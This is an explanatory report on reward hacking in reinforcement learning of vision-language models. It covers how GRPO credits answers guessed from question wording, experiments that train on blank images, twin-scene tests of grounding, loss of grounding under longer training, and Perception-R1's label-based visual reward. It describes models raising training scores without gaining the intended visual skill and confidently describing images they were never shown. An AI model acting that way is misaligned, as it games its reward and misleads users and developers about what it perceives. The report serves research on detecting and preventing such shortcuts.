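# Self-generated rewards and reward hacking in reinforcement learning for vision-language models

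## How vision-language models are trained by reward, and why they guess instead of look

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and produces text, such as answers to questions about photographs, charts and documents, or draft reports on medical scans. Many developers now end the training of a VLM with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question about an image, a rule gives each response a numerical score (the reward), and an update to the model makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The simplest rule compares the final answer with a known correct answer. But a model can often reach the correct answer from the wording of the question and general knowledge, and this rule gives such a response the same reward as one based on a correct reading of the image.

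One possible remedy is to also reward the visual step. People or other models can label this step, but that adds expense, and the labels may no longer fit the model once training has changed it. Self-generated rewards instead come from the model being trained, for example from its own descriptions of the image or from agreement among its answers. Every kind of reward is open to reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

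### From image to answer

Most VLMs have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model reads the converted vectors and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement and gives CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, as a typical encoder. The design does not require the answer to depend on the image. A language model could give the image vectors almost no weight and still write fluent and often correct text.

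Training has three stages. In pretraining, the language model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text, and the encoder learns from captioned pictures. Developers then train the joined system on images with text so that the language model can use the projector's output. In instruction tuning, developers supply images, questions and reference answers, and adjust the weights to make each reference answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and learns from their scores. At this stage the model is usually called the policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible response, and a response sampled from it during training is called a rollout.

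Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on an automatic check, such as running unit tests on code or comparing the answer to a mathematical or visual question with the known answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that these checks are objective but narrow, because they cover only the final answer and not the steps that led to it.

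### One group of five rollouts

The most common algorithm for RLVR in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. It needs no separate network to estimate how good a response is. The policy produces a group of G rollouts for the same question, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group. The advantage of rollout i is

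A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens of the rollout more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, in proportion to its size. Most implementations also limit how far one update can move the policy, and many add a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

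Take an invented case: a photograph of a fruit bowl, the question "How many bananas are in the bowl?", and the correct answer 3.

| Rollout | How it arrives at its answer | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | counts the bananas in the image | 3 | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | counts, but misses one behind an apple | 2 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 3 | counts, but takes a lemon for a banana | 4 | 0 | −0.82 |
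| 4 | picks a likely number for a fruit bowl | 3 | 1 | +1.22 |
| 5 | answers "I cannot tell" | none | 0 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.4 and the variance is (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 5 = 0.24, so the standard deviation is √0.24 ≈ 0.49. A correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49 = +1.22, and an incorrect one gets (0 − 0.4) / 0.49 = −0.82. Rollout 4 gets the same advantage as rollout 1, and that advantage applies to all of its text, including any invented remark about three bananas lying side by side. The update makes rollouts 2 and 3 less likely, even though they did depend on the image.

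A single group is noisy, but the noise partly averages out over many groups. Suppose that reading the image gives the correct answer on a share p of the questions and guessing does so on a share g. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage for reading is higher than the advantage for guessing by p − g on average. If guessing succeeds 25% of the time and reading 90%, the reward pushes the policy firmly towards reading. If the question's wording nearly determines the answer, the push almost disappears. If the model still reads badly, so that p is below g, a reward for the final answer moves the policy away from the image. When every rollout in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so a policy that guesses well on such questions gets no correction.

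### Hallucinations and shortcuts

Visual hallucinations and language shortcuts are easy to confuse. A visual hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support. A model takes a language shortcut when it reaches the answer through text patterns or prior knowledge, without using the image. Rollout 3 above contains a hallucination but no shortcut, because the model took the count from the picture and got it wrong.

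Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) give an example of a shortcut in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* Photographs of camels usually have a desert in the background, so a model that is shown one and asked where camels live can correctly answer "desert" from its training text. If the photograph instead shows a camel in a snowy field and the model says the camel is standing in a desert, the shortcut has produced a hallucination.

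In the extreme case, a model describes an image that nobody supplied. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call this a mirage and distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to a real image. They removed the images from questions in 20 categories and gave the questions to recent models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt in more than 60% of cases. When asked for a diagnosis from a missing scan or skin photograph, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease far more often than it reported a normal finding.

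When an image is present, a shortcut is much harder to detect, because the text of a response may look the same whether or not the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) compares responses to the same question with and without its image, and treats the result as a behavioural proxy for image use. It is only a proxy because the two answers will also agree when the model did use the image and the image happened to confirm what the text suggested.

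### Withholding the image

Several groups used the same comparison on finished models in 2026 to estimate how large the shortcut is, and their figures differ widely. Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on six benchmarks and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The ratio ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones near the top.

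They also fine-tuned a text-only model of 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the held-out test, this model beat every frontier VLM in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that a model can score well on ReXVQA without seeing the images. The ratios of scores without images to scores with them are harder to interpret because they don't correct for chance. On questions with four options, a model that scores 50% with the image and guesses at random without it would score about 25% without it, giving a ratio of one half.

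Chance matters even more for a count in Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They gave five models 4,751 questions from ten datasets with the images removed, and at least one model answered correctly on 2,190 of them (46%). This happened on 61.0% of the 2,280 multiple-choice questions, 86.2% of the 536 yes/no questions and 17.5% of the 1,935 open-ended questions. About 85% of the correctly answered questions were therefore multiple-choice or yes/no, formats in which guessing often succeeds.

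Five random guesses at a yes/no question include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1/2)^5, or 96.9%. Ahmed and colleagues put the corresponding figure for their multiple-choice questions at 69.9%. The models scored below chance on both types, partly because they sometimes declined to answer, and one of them, GPT-5.5, returned an empty response 79% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues accept that the yes/no and multiple-choice counts are weak evidence of a shortcut. The open-ended questions that the models got right are better evidence because they have no comparable chance level, but there are far fewer of them.

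*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that points the other way. It tested six of the smaller open-weight models on 540 images from 21 public datasets, using the original questions. The models answered 40–69% of the questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. Removing the image also lowered accuracy by 16 to 45 points, depending on the model, on four sets of harder questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about the same images. Random picks would score well above 5–9% on yes/no or four-option questions, so either few of the original questions could be answered by picking an option or the models often declined to answer.

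These findings are compatible because many benchmark questions can be answered without the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks by having five models answer each question eight times from the text alone. They averaged over the forty answers to each question, so one lucky guess has little effect. Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests college-level subject knowledge. They discarded yes/no questions with text-only accuracy above 80% and questions of other types with text-only accuracy above 50%, which removed 9,465 questions (40.7%). They attribute the high text-only accuracy to wording or options that leave only one plausible answer, and to questions about facts that a language model has already learned.

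Singla and colleagues also took some of their images from AI2D, so the choice of dataset cannot be the whole explanation. Yuan and colleagues tested mostly commercial models, which probably have more general knowledge than the small open ones. The prompt also affects the score. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they prompted it as though the image were there.

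Still, how much the image helps varies greatly between types of question, even for the same models. On DocVQA, which asks about the content of scanned documents, the five models in Ahmed and colleagues' test averaged 12% without the image and 89% with it. On MedXpertQA-MM, which asks expert medical questions, they averaged 41% and 43%. So p − g is 77 points for the documents and about one point for the medical questions (the averages are rounded). Rewarding correct answers on questions like the medical ones would give a policy with these abilities almost no incentive to use the image.

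Ahmed and colleagues also give a formal version for supervised training. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest loss that a model can reach while ignoring the image exceeds the lowest loss that any model can reach by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The quantity on the left is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the answers to some type of yes/no question split evenly and the image always settles them, the image adds 1 bit. If 90% of the answers are "yes", it adds only 0.47 bits. When the quantity is close to zero, the training loss cannot distinguish a model that reads the image from one that ignores it, and more data of the same sort does not help.

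Removing the whole image can show whether a model uses the picture, but not how much of it the model uses. Lan and colleagues tested models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Without an image, the models fell to near chance. But when the researchers randomly deleted three quarters of the image tokens, two of the models lost only about 3% in accuracy. This is partly because the encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens still carried some of what was deleted. But blacking out or blurring much of the original picture also reduced accuracy less than one would expect.

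### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models guess, some better supported than others. The conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q) indicates when a model loses little by ignoring the image, but not why it would learn to ignore it.

The best-supported explanation for this guessing is that grading favors it. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 on average and "I cannot tell" earns nothing, which is why rollout 5 in the fruit-bowl group got the same reward as the wrong answers. Supervised training has a similar bias, because nearly every example has a valid image and a definite answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by changing the training examples for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and measuring how often it answered as if a blank or unrelated image supported the question. The original model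 did so on 44.7% of such inputs. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples alone raised the rate to 96.4%. When fine-tuning also included blank and wrong images, with a refusal as the target answer, the rate was 6.1%, but the model also failed to answer 22% of the questions with valid images. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images helped much less, leaving the rate at 77.3%.

This experiment used an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation would be. However, it used supervised training, so extending its result to rewards is an inference. Lan and colleagues add that allowing models to abstain is not enough. They offered seven models "unknown" as a third option beside yes and no, and six of them almost never chose it when the image was removed.

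A closely related explanation is that the reward does not score the visual step. This is true by construction, and Wang and colleagues count it among the main causes of reward hacking in VLMs, but how much damage it does is less certain. Singla and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on questions that needed the image, with a reward for correct, properly formatted answers. Accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points on held-out questions. On questions from sources outside the training data, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on which set of questions the model had trained on. The test sets were small, and some of the gain on held-out questions may come from better formatting. Higher accuracy is also only indirect evidence that the model uses the image. Training runs with the images blanked out can test this more directly. Even so, rewarding answers to suitable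 questions does not inevitably make a model worse at using images.

Another proposal is that models reproduce pairings that are common in their training data, such as fish with water. To test this, Lin and colleagues generated pictures that break the usual pairings, such as a boat in a bathroom and a black banana, and had five experts check the pictures and the questions about them. The best model scored about 60% on the 4,698 questions, while human participants scored 96.04%. The gap fits the proposal, but odd synthetic pictures may be harder for other reasons, and the test does not measure how often each pairing occurred in training.

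Lan and colleagues come closer to a mechanism by editing real photographs. When they blacked out only the pixels of the object they were asking about, models still said it was present in 67–94% of the POPE images. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, the rate was 27–63%, although the correct answer was always "no". With no image at all, the models showed little preference for "yes". The persistent "yes" must therefore come largely from the rest of the scene, such as a baseball field where one would expect a glove. Co-occurrence seems to be a real cause, but in these cases it works through the image and not through the text alone, so a test that removes the entire image would miss it.

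Many researchers also suspect an imbalance between a strong language model and a weaker visual side. Ahmed and colleagues argue that heavy pretraining lets the text explain most answers from the start, leaving little error for the visual pathway to learn from. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect and some of it fits poorly. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate of answers to blank and wrong images falls from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 28.1% at 72 billion, although most of the added parameters belong to the language model. If the imbalance alone explained guessing, the rate should rise. Singla and colleagues froze the image encoder in their GRPO runs and trained only the language layers. To the extent that their gains reflect better use of the image, the encoder's output already contained information that the language model had failed to use.

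The evidence is weakest for the claim that long reasoning makes models neglect the image. The proposed mechanism is that each new token depends on more and more of the model's own text, so the image would eventually have little influence. Wang and colleagues describe a "thinking over seeing" tendency, in which models build plausible chains of reasoning on false visual premises. This shows a pattern in the responses, but not that length causes it. Asadi and colleagues found that extended reasoning raised accuracy both with and without the image, which suggests that it makes text-only inference more effective. Their test does not settle whether it also makes models rely less on the image.

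### Reward hacking and the sources of a visual reward

Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as optimization that shifts probability towards responses that raise the proxy r̃, the score used in training, while lowering the true objective r*, which is what the developers want from a response. This report follows a looser use of the term that also covers cases where the proxy rises and the true objective merely fails to improve. In an example from their survey, some models that had to draw a box around an object learned to draw it around the entire image, which raised the measured hit rate without locating the object. The danger tends to grow as optimization continues, because the policy moves towards kinds of response on which nobody has checked the proxy.

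Whether a lucky guess counts as reward hacking depends on the purpose of the reward. It is reward hacking if the developers used correct answers as a proxy for reading the image, but not if they only wanted correct answers to the same kind of questions used in training. Rewarding the visual step directly would train the model to read the image, but each source of such a reward has its own weakness.

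People can describe images or compare pairs of responses, and developers can train a reward model on those comparisons. Human labeling is expensive, and the reward model reduces many considerations to a single number. Another model can provide the labels more cheaply, but the policy may learn to exploit that model's blind spots. The policy can also generate its own reward, which then changes as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside grounding can settle on shared errors, and they cite work in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator.

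Finally, a task can be built so that the correct response is known without anyone labelling the picture. If a program replaces an image with a black rectangle, the right response is to decline, and Ahmed and colleagues built their training targets this way. Such tasks can contain their own shortcuts. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports checks on existing tests of whether a model recognises unanswerable questions. In one subset of the MM-UPD benchmark, a classifier that received only the question text separated the answerable from the unanswerable items perfectly, because the makers had created the unanswerable ones by removing options or using stock phrases. In a subset of another benchmark, TUBench, traces left by masking the images also revealed the label perfectly. On a set built to avoid such cues, the same kind of classifier did no better than chance. A policy rewarded for declining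 on the flawed items could earn that reward by recognising the stock phrase or the mask, without checking whether the picture answers the question.

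## Training on blank images: what a reward for correct answers teaches

Withholding images from a trained model shows whether its answers depend on them, but not where its ability came from. To investigate that, researchers can withhold images during training and restore them for the test. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2026) did this with geometry problems. Models trained without diagrams improved between half and four fifths as much as models trained normally.

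### Four versions of one training run

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 1,288 questions from Geometry3K, a collection of school geometry problems with diagrams. They used GRPO for 100 steps and rewarded a response only if its final answer was correct. They froze the image encoder, so training changed only the language model.

The four conditions differed in what came with each question: its real diagram, a text description of the diagram, a uniform gray canvas, or nothing. A copy of the same model had written the descriptions without seeing the questions. Ye and colleagues ran each condition three times and tested the resulting models on 601 new questions, with the real diagram, with a gray canvas and with no image. The untrained model's accuracy on these three tests was 0.175, 0.090 and 0.068. The table shows the average gains over these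 baselines.

| Training input | Gain with real test images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain with gray test images | Gain with no test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | +0.238 | 1 | +0.019 | +0.036 |
| Description | +0.171 | 0.72 | +0.024 | +0.037 |
| Question only | +0.137 | 0.57 | +0.015 | +0.044 |
| Gray canvas | +0.125 | 0.52 | +0.014 | +0.032 |

The effect was larger with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 0.235 to 0.483 after training on real diagrams and to 0.428 after training on gray canvases, so the gray canvases produced 0.78 of the gain from real diagrams. The 95% interval for this fraction, 0.64 to 0.92, reflects uncertainty from the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs, because each condition was run only once.

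Although these models improved without seeing diagrams in training, most of their gains disappear when the image is removed at test time. They therefore did not simply learn to guess geometry answers from the wording.

This is possible because solving a problem takes several abilities, and training may improve only some of them. Suppose a diagram shows a right triangle with legs marked 6 and 8, and the question asks for the hypotenuse. Before training, the model reads both numbers correctly but gets the calculation wrong. Practice on text alone could teach it to apply the Pythagorean theorem reliably. It would then answer 10 when given the diagram, even though it reads diagrams no better than before. Without the diagram, it would still fail because it wouldn't have the two lengths.

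Part of the gain comes from better answer formatting. The scoring program could not find an answer in the untrained model's responses to 104 of the 601 questions, and these questions account for about 30% of the gain from training on real diagrams. Formatting doesn't explain all of the gain, because on the other 497 questions, training on gray canvases still produced 51% of the gain that training on real diagrams did.

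The share of 0.52 also can't be read as "half visual, half not", because real diagrams may have improved the calculation too. A policy that cannot see the diagram is right less often, so fewer of its groups contain both correct and incorrect rollouts, and it gets less feedback of any kind, including on its calculation. The result for descriptions fits this explanation, since they restored some of the missing information as text and also some of the gain.

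### Do other groups find the same?

*SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same control with black images on physics problems that GPT-5-mini had selected because they seemed to need their diagrams. Its test presents each problem in four versions, from text alone to a single picture containing the diagram and the handwritten question. Normal training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 9.9% to 18.3% on the text version and from 6.4% to 10.8% on the picture version. Training on black images raised them slightly more, to 20.9% and 13.0%.

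Xiang and colleagues point out that the accuracy gap between the text and picture versions widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 after normal training and 7.9 after training on black images. Some widening is expected when accuracy doubles everywhere. Accuracy on the picture version was 65% of accuracy on the text version before training, 59% after normal training and 62% after training on black images. Neither the gap nor the ratio suggests that normal training made the model better at diagrams in particular.

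Xiang and colleagues also deleted parts of the training text. The best gain from black-image training on MathVerse, a benchmark of visual mathematics, was about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted and close to zero with all of it deleted, so the model was learning from the text. They suggest that although a single problem may be unsolvable without its image, thousands of such problems share formulas, answer ranges and styles of question that a model can learn. Images did help on two physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, where normal training of the same model was clearly better than black-image training.

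*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) reports gains from GRPO training on blank images and on images that gave wrong information. An earlier paper, *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025), trained models on text alone and tested them on pictures. When finding the areas of pictured shapes, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.0% after reinforcement learning and 20.8% after supervised training, both far below its score on the same task in text.

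Results from tests without images are less clear. In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on real images and then removed the images at test. Average accuracy over six benchmarks fell only from 62.0% to 58.3%, far above the 43.0% the model scored with images before training. When they trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removing the images raised accuracy slightly, from 55.8% to 56.3%. These results seem quite different from Ye and colleagues' result, where almost none of the gain remained.

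The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the difference, because some are much easier to answer from text than others. But one of Gao and colleagues' results is hard to accept. Their DAPO model scored 65.4% with blank images on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics in visual contexts. On the 1,000-question version that Ye and colleagues used, even a model that answered all 539 multiple-choice questions correctly would need a quarter of the others to reach that score. Ye and colleagues measured 36.6% for the untrained 7B model without images. Gao and colleagues may have used different questions, scored answers more leniently, or failed to remove the images properly. Until someone repeats their test, this score is weak evidence that ordinary training makes images redundant.

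### Scoring twin scenes

An ordinary benchmark score mixes reading the picture with everything else, and it credits lucky guesses. Ye and colleagues first corrected for the guesses. If a model scores a_image with the image and a_blind without it, and chance is c, the share of its ability that survives without the image is

ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

On BLINK, a multiple-choice test of visual perception, the untrained 3B model scored 0.493 with the image and 0.409 without it. The plain ratio of 0.83 understates how much the images matter, because chance on BLINK is 0.377. The corrected share is only 0.27. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, the plain ratio is similar, at 0.85, but the corrected share is 0.66.

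To measure reading by itself, they generated pairs of twin scenes. The question is the same for both twins, but one fact in the picture differs, so the correct answers differ as well. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly:

PairAcc = (1/N) × Σ C_a × C_b

where N is the number of pairs and C_a and C_b are 1 for a correct answer on each twin and 0 otherwise. A model that ignores the image receives the same input twice. If it always picks its most probable answer, it gives the same answer twice, and no answer is correct for both twins. At least one of the two factors is then zero for every pair, so the score is exactly zero. The proof needs the fixed choice of answer: a model that picked at random between the two correct answers would get both right on a quarter of the pairs.

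Geometry training made the 3B model better at reading the value at a marked point, whether it trained on real diagrams or gray canvases, but hardly any better at finding a named point. On 300 pairs of plots in which an arrow marks the point to read, the untrained model scored 0.320. Training on real diagrams added 0.143, and training on gray canvases added 0.138. On 600 pairs in which the question names a point and the model has to locate it, the untrained model scored 0.455. Training on real diagrams added only 0.018, which is statistically equivalent to no change within a margin of 0.05, and training on gray canvases lowered the score by 0.028.

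The 7B model did learn a little from the diagrams. Its score on named points rose by 0.035 after training on real images and by 0.012 after training on gray canvases, and the smaller gain could be noise.

### Four hundred steps

Grounding got worse with longer training. Ye and colleagues trained two 3B models on real diagrams for 400 steps, this time letting the image encoder change too. Accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 0.175 to nearly 0.5 at step 200, then ended at 0.436 and 0.453 in the two runs. Pair accuracy on named points rose slightly up to step 100 and then fell, ending at 0.407 and 0.413, below the untrained model's 0.455. They call this loss "grounding corrosion".

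Both runs looked successful on the benchmark. If the reward was meant to teach the model to read diagrams, this is reward hacking even in the strict sense of Wang and colleagues' survey, because the score rose while that ability fell. The loss is modest, however, and in one run its 95% interval only just excludes zero. The cause is also unknown, because these runs differed from the 100-step runs in training length, encoder, question selection and reward, and there was no gray-canvas run of the same length.

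In the shorter runs, each of the three models trained on gray canvases failed 45 to 51 named-point pairs that the untrained model had solved. All three were wrong on 40 of these images, and on 39 of those they gave the same wrong answer. The most common shared error was answering 1 when the correct coordinate was −1. For 29 of the 39, at least one model trained on real diagrams also gave that wrong answer, so gray canvases cannot be the only cause. Perhaps training on geometry, where most answers are positive lengths and angles, made the models less likely to give negative numbers, but this is a guess.

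### Changing the task and keeping the reward

If a reward for correct answers teaches a model only what it needs to earn the reward, one option is to write questions it cannot answer without looking at the image. Ye and colleagues built such questions from plots of labelled points. In one scene with eight points, the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which is K8 at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the twin scene, K8 has moved to (6, −1) and is still the lowest point, so the answer is 6. The question never mentions K8, so the model has to find the point before it can read the coordinate. Ye and colleagues call this "discovery".

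The task also has to be learnable, which for GRPO means that groups must contain both correct and incorrect rollouts. If each rollout is correct with probability p, a group of five contains both outcomes with probability

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

This is 94% when p is 0.5 and 1.5% when p is 0.003, the rate at which the untrained 7B model answered the new questions without images.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained, with its encoder frozen, on 2,880 prompts with 8 or 12 points per scene. Half the prompts asked for a coordinate, and half asked only for the label of the point in question. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half was for correct formatting. Each response was scored separately, so the twins affected the training data but not the reward.

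On new scenes with 20 points, more crowded than any in training, discovery accuracy rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 steps and to 0.875 after 100. A second run with a different random seed reached 0.895. The training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on the crowded scenes used to track progress kept rising until step 75, so stopping when the reward levelled off would have missed much of the improvement.

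### Three controls

When the test images were replaced with gray canvases, the trained model's discovery accuracy was zero, so its answers depend on the image. The score was exactly zero partly because the model always answers 0 without a picture, and no point in these scenes has that coordinate. A model whose default answer was sometimes correct would score a few percent.

The other two controls changed the training. One replaced every training image with a gray canvas. The second kept the images but added a text description to each prompt. A 72B model wrote the descriptions without seeing the questions, but they often contained the answer. Using only the description, the untrained 7B model could answer 58.0% of the discovery questions about 8-point scenes and 44.5% of those about 12-point scenes. The table gives the range over three runs after 30 steps. All discovery tests used 20-point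 scenes with the image and no description.

| Training input | Share of correct answers in training at step 30 | Discovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.425 |
| Real image | 0.97–0.99 | 0.730–0.760 |
| Gray canvas | 0.02–0.05 | 0.350–0.420 |
| Real image and description | 0.97–0.99 | 0.515–0.570 |

Training on gray canvases worked very well on Geometry3K but achieved nothing on the new questions. This confirms that the new questions cannot be learned without images, but it does not prove much more, because the policy produced almost no correct answers to learn from.

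The descriptions are the more informative control, because the policy trained with them earned as much reward as the one trained on images alone. Its average gain was 0.120, nearly two thirds smaller than the 0.323 for images alone. The lack of a description at test does not fully explain this gap, since accuracy reached at most 0.655 when Ye and colleagues supplied one at test as well. The images, questions and reward were the same for both policies, so an easier route to the answer was enough to prevent most of the visual learning. The policy with descriptions still improved, so it must have made some use of the images.

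### How far the result reaches

The training questions are all about synthetic plots of points. The improvement carried over to named-point scenes that Ye and colleagues had built before they made the training set, where pair accuracy rose from 0.768 to 0.948. On marked plots and tables drawn in other styles, it rose by at most 0.053. The untrained model was already almost perfect on the tables, but it had plenty of room to improve on the marked plots. The evidence therefore supports better reading of one kind of coordinate plot. It is not yet known whether the method would work for photographs or medical scans, where changing exactly one fact is much harder.

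Training only on these constructed scenes also lowered accuracy on other tasks. After 30 steps, accuracy fell from 0.682 to 0.532 on MathVista and from 0.509 to 0.419 on 4,239 ordinary visual questions, where most of the losses were in multiple-choice items. Training on a mixture with one third constructed scenes avoided these losses. It raised discovery by 0.275, compared with 0.330 for constructed scenes alone, and gave an accuracy of 0.519 on the ordinary questions. Training only on ordinary questions gave 0.548 on those questions and did not improve discovery. Each figure comes from a single run.

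Ye and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5-VL models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They examined Gemma-3 and InternVL3 but did not train them. Xiang and colleagues also used Qwen models for their black-image runs. Ye and colleagues cite a finding by Rulin Shao and others that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the reward is random or wrong. Such models might also improve unusually well without images, so the share of 0.78 may not hold for other families or for much larger models. The paper by Ye and colleagues is also a preprint. The contrast on the constructed scenes seems more reliable than the exact shares, because it appeared in all four seeds and on another 1,332 held-out questions.

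### Claims that a reward improved perception

Many papers propose a new reward, report higher benchmark scores and conclude that the model's perception has improved. The blank-image runs show that higher scores are not enough to support this conclusion. On Geometry3K, the 7B model gained 0.193 from training without diagrams, and the gains reported for new methods over plain GRPO are usually much smaller. For example, Gao and colleagues add a training term that makes the model's output change when parts of the image are masked. This raised their 7B model's average on general benchmarks from 62.0% to 65.2%. A gain of this size could come from better use of the image, better calculation or better formatting.

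A higher score on a test that looks more visual does not by itself show that a model sees better. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that RLVR on visual puzzles raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking by 4.8 points on a benchmark designed to depend on vision rather than language. The gain was smaller on visual tracking, the skill hardest to put into words, and the paper attributes this to RLVR working mainly through longer verbal reasoning. A score may also barely change with how much a model sees, as Lan and colleagues found on POPE.

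A stronger case would compare four training runs, using the old and new rewards with both real and blank images. If the new reward improves visual learning, it should widen the gap between the real and blank runs, not just raise both. The comparison works only if the model can still earn some reward without images. If the reward is for describing the picture correctly, a run on blank images would fail for lack of feedback, as the gray-canvas run did on the coordinate scenes, and we would learn little about what the new reward adds. It is then more useful to keep the image, add the needed information to the prompt as text during training, and test on twin scenes without the text.

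## Perception-R1: fixed visual labels and a changing model

One way to reward the visual step is to list facts about each training image in advance and reward the policy for stating them. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2025) did this for geometry problems. Its facts are external visual labels, because another model supplied them. The labels stay fixed while the policy changes, and they remain true because they describe the image. They are therefore much less open to the criticism that a fixed reward falls out of step with a changing policy, a mismatch known as drift, and becomes easier to exploit. That criticism is a serious one for some fixed scorers.

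### Where the labels come from

Xiao and colleagues started from the 2,101 training problems of Geometry3K, the collection that Ye and colleagues used for their gray-canvas runs. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a commercial VLM from Google, generated a worked solution to each problem, and Xiao and colleagues kept the solutions that reached the correct answer. Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only language model, then extracted from each of these solutions the facts that came from the diagram rather than the problem text. This left 1,442 labeled problems.

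In one problem, a circle with centre G has radius 26, and the question asks for DE, half of the chord DF. The labels include "GE = 10" and "GE is perpendicular to DF". A solver who reads both facts from the diagram can apply the Pythagorean theorem to get DE = √(26² − 10²) = 24.

Xiao and colleagues checked 100 of the labelled problems by hand and found minor errors in four. Of 99 labels they sorted by origin, 81 could only have come from the image, 10 needed some reasoning, and 8 repeated the problem text. On GeoQA+, another geometry dataset, only 29 of 114 labels were purely visual, so the same procedure would have mostly rewarded reasoning and copying the question. They trained on Geometry3K for this reason.

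The labels were cheap. Gemini and Qwen together generated about 1.1 million tokens to produce them.

### From a list of facts to a reward

During training, Qwen2.5-32B also acts as the judge. It receives the list of labels and the policy's response, but not the image. For each label j it returns o_j = 1 if the response contains the fact and 0 if it doesn't. With m labels, the visual reward is

r_v = (o_1 + … + o_m) / m

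and the total reward is

r = 0.1 r_f + 0.9 r_a + 0.7 r_v + r_p

where r_f is 1 for correct formatting, r_a is 1 for a correct answer, and r_p is a penalty for repeated phrases. Xiao and colleagues added the penalty because the visual reward had made the policy repeat itself.

The table shows an invented group of four responses to the chord problem, with the two labels above, correct formatting and no repetition.

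| Response | Labels stated | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the diagram and calculates correctly | 2 | right | 1.7 | +1.40 | +1 |
| Guesses 24 | 0 | right | 1.0 | +0.18 | +1 |
| Reads the diagram but slips in the calculation | 2 | wrong | 0.8 | −0.18 | −1 |
| Misreads the diagram | 0 | wrong | 0.1 | −1.40 | −1 |

The guess still gets a positive advantage, but a much smaller one than the response that used the diagram. The labels also help when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, because the visual reward can still differ between responses. The weight of 0.7 makes no difference in such groups, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why weights from 0.1 to 0.9 all gave similar results.

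The judge is instructed to check only whether a fact is present, so the reward measures how many of the listed facts a response includes. A response that gives GE as 10 in one line and 12 in another could therefore earn full marks, and a hallucination about anything outside the list is not penalized unless it makes the answer wrong.

### What the labels added

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general visual reasoning. These are the average scores:

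| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4 |
| GRPO with a reward for answers and format | 50.6 |
| The same with the repetition penalty | 51.7 |
| The same with the labels but no penalty | 51.6 |
| Labels and penalty (Perception-R1) | 53.0 |

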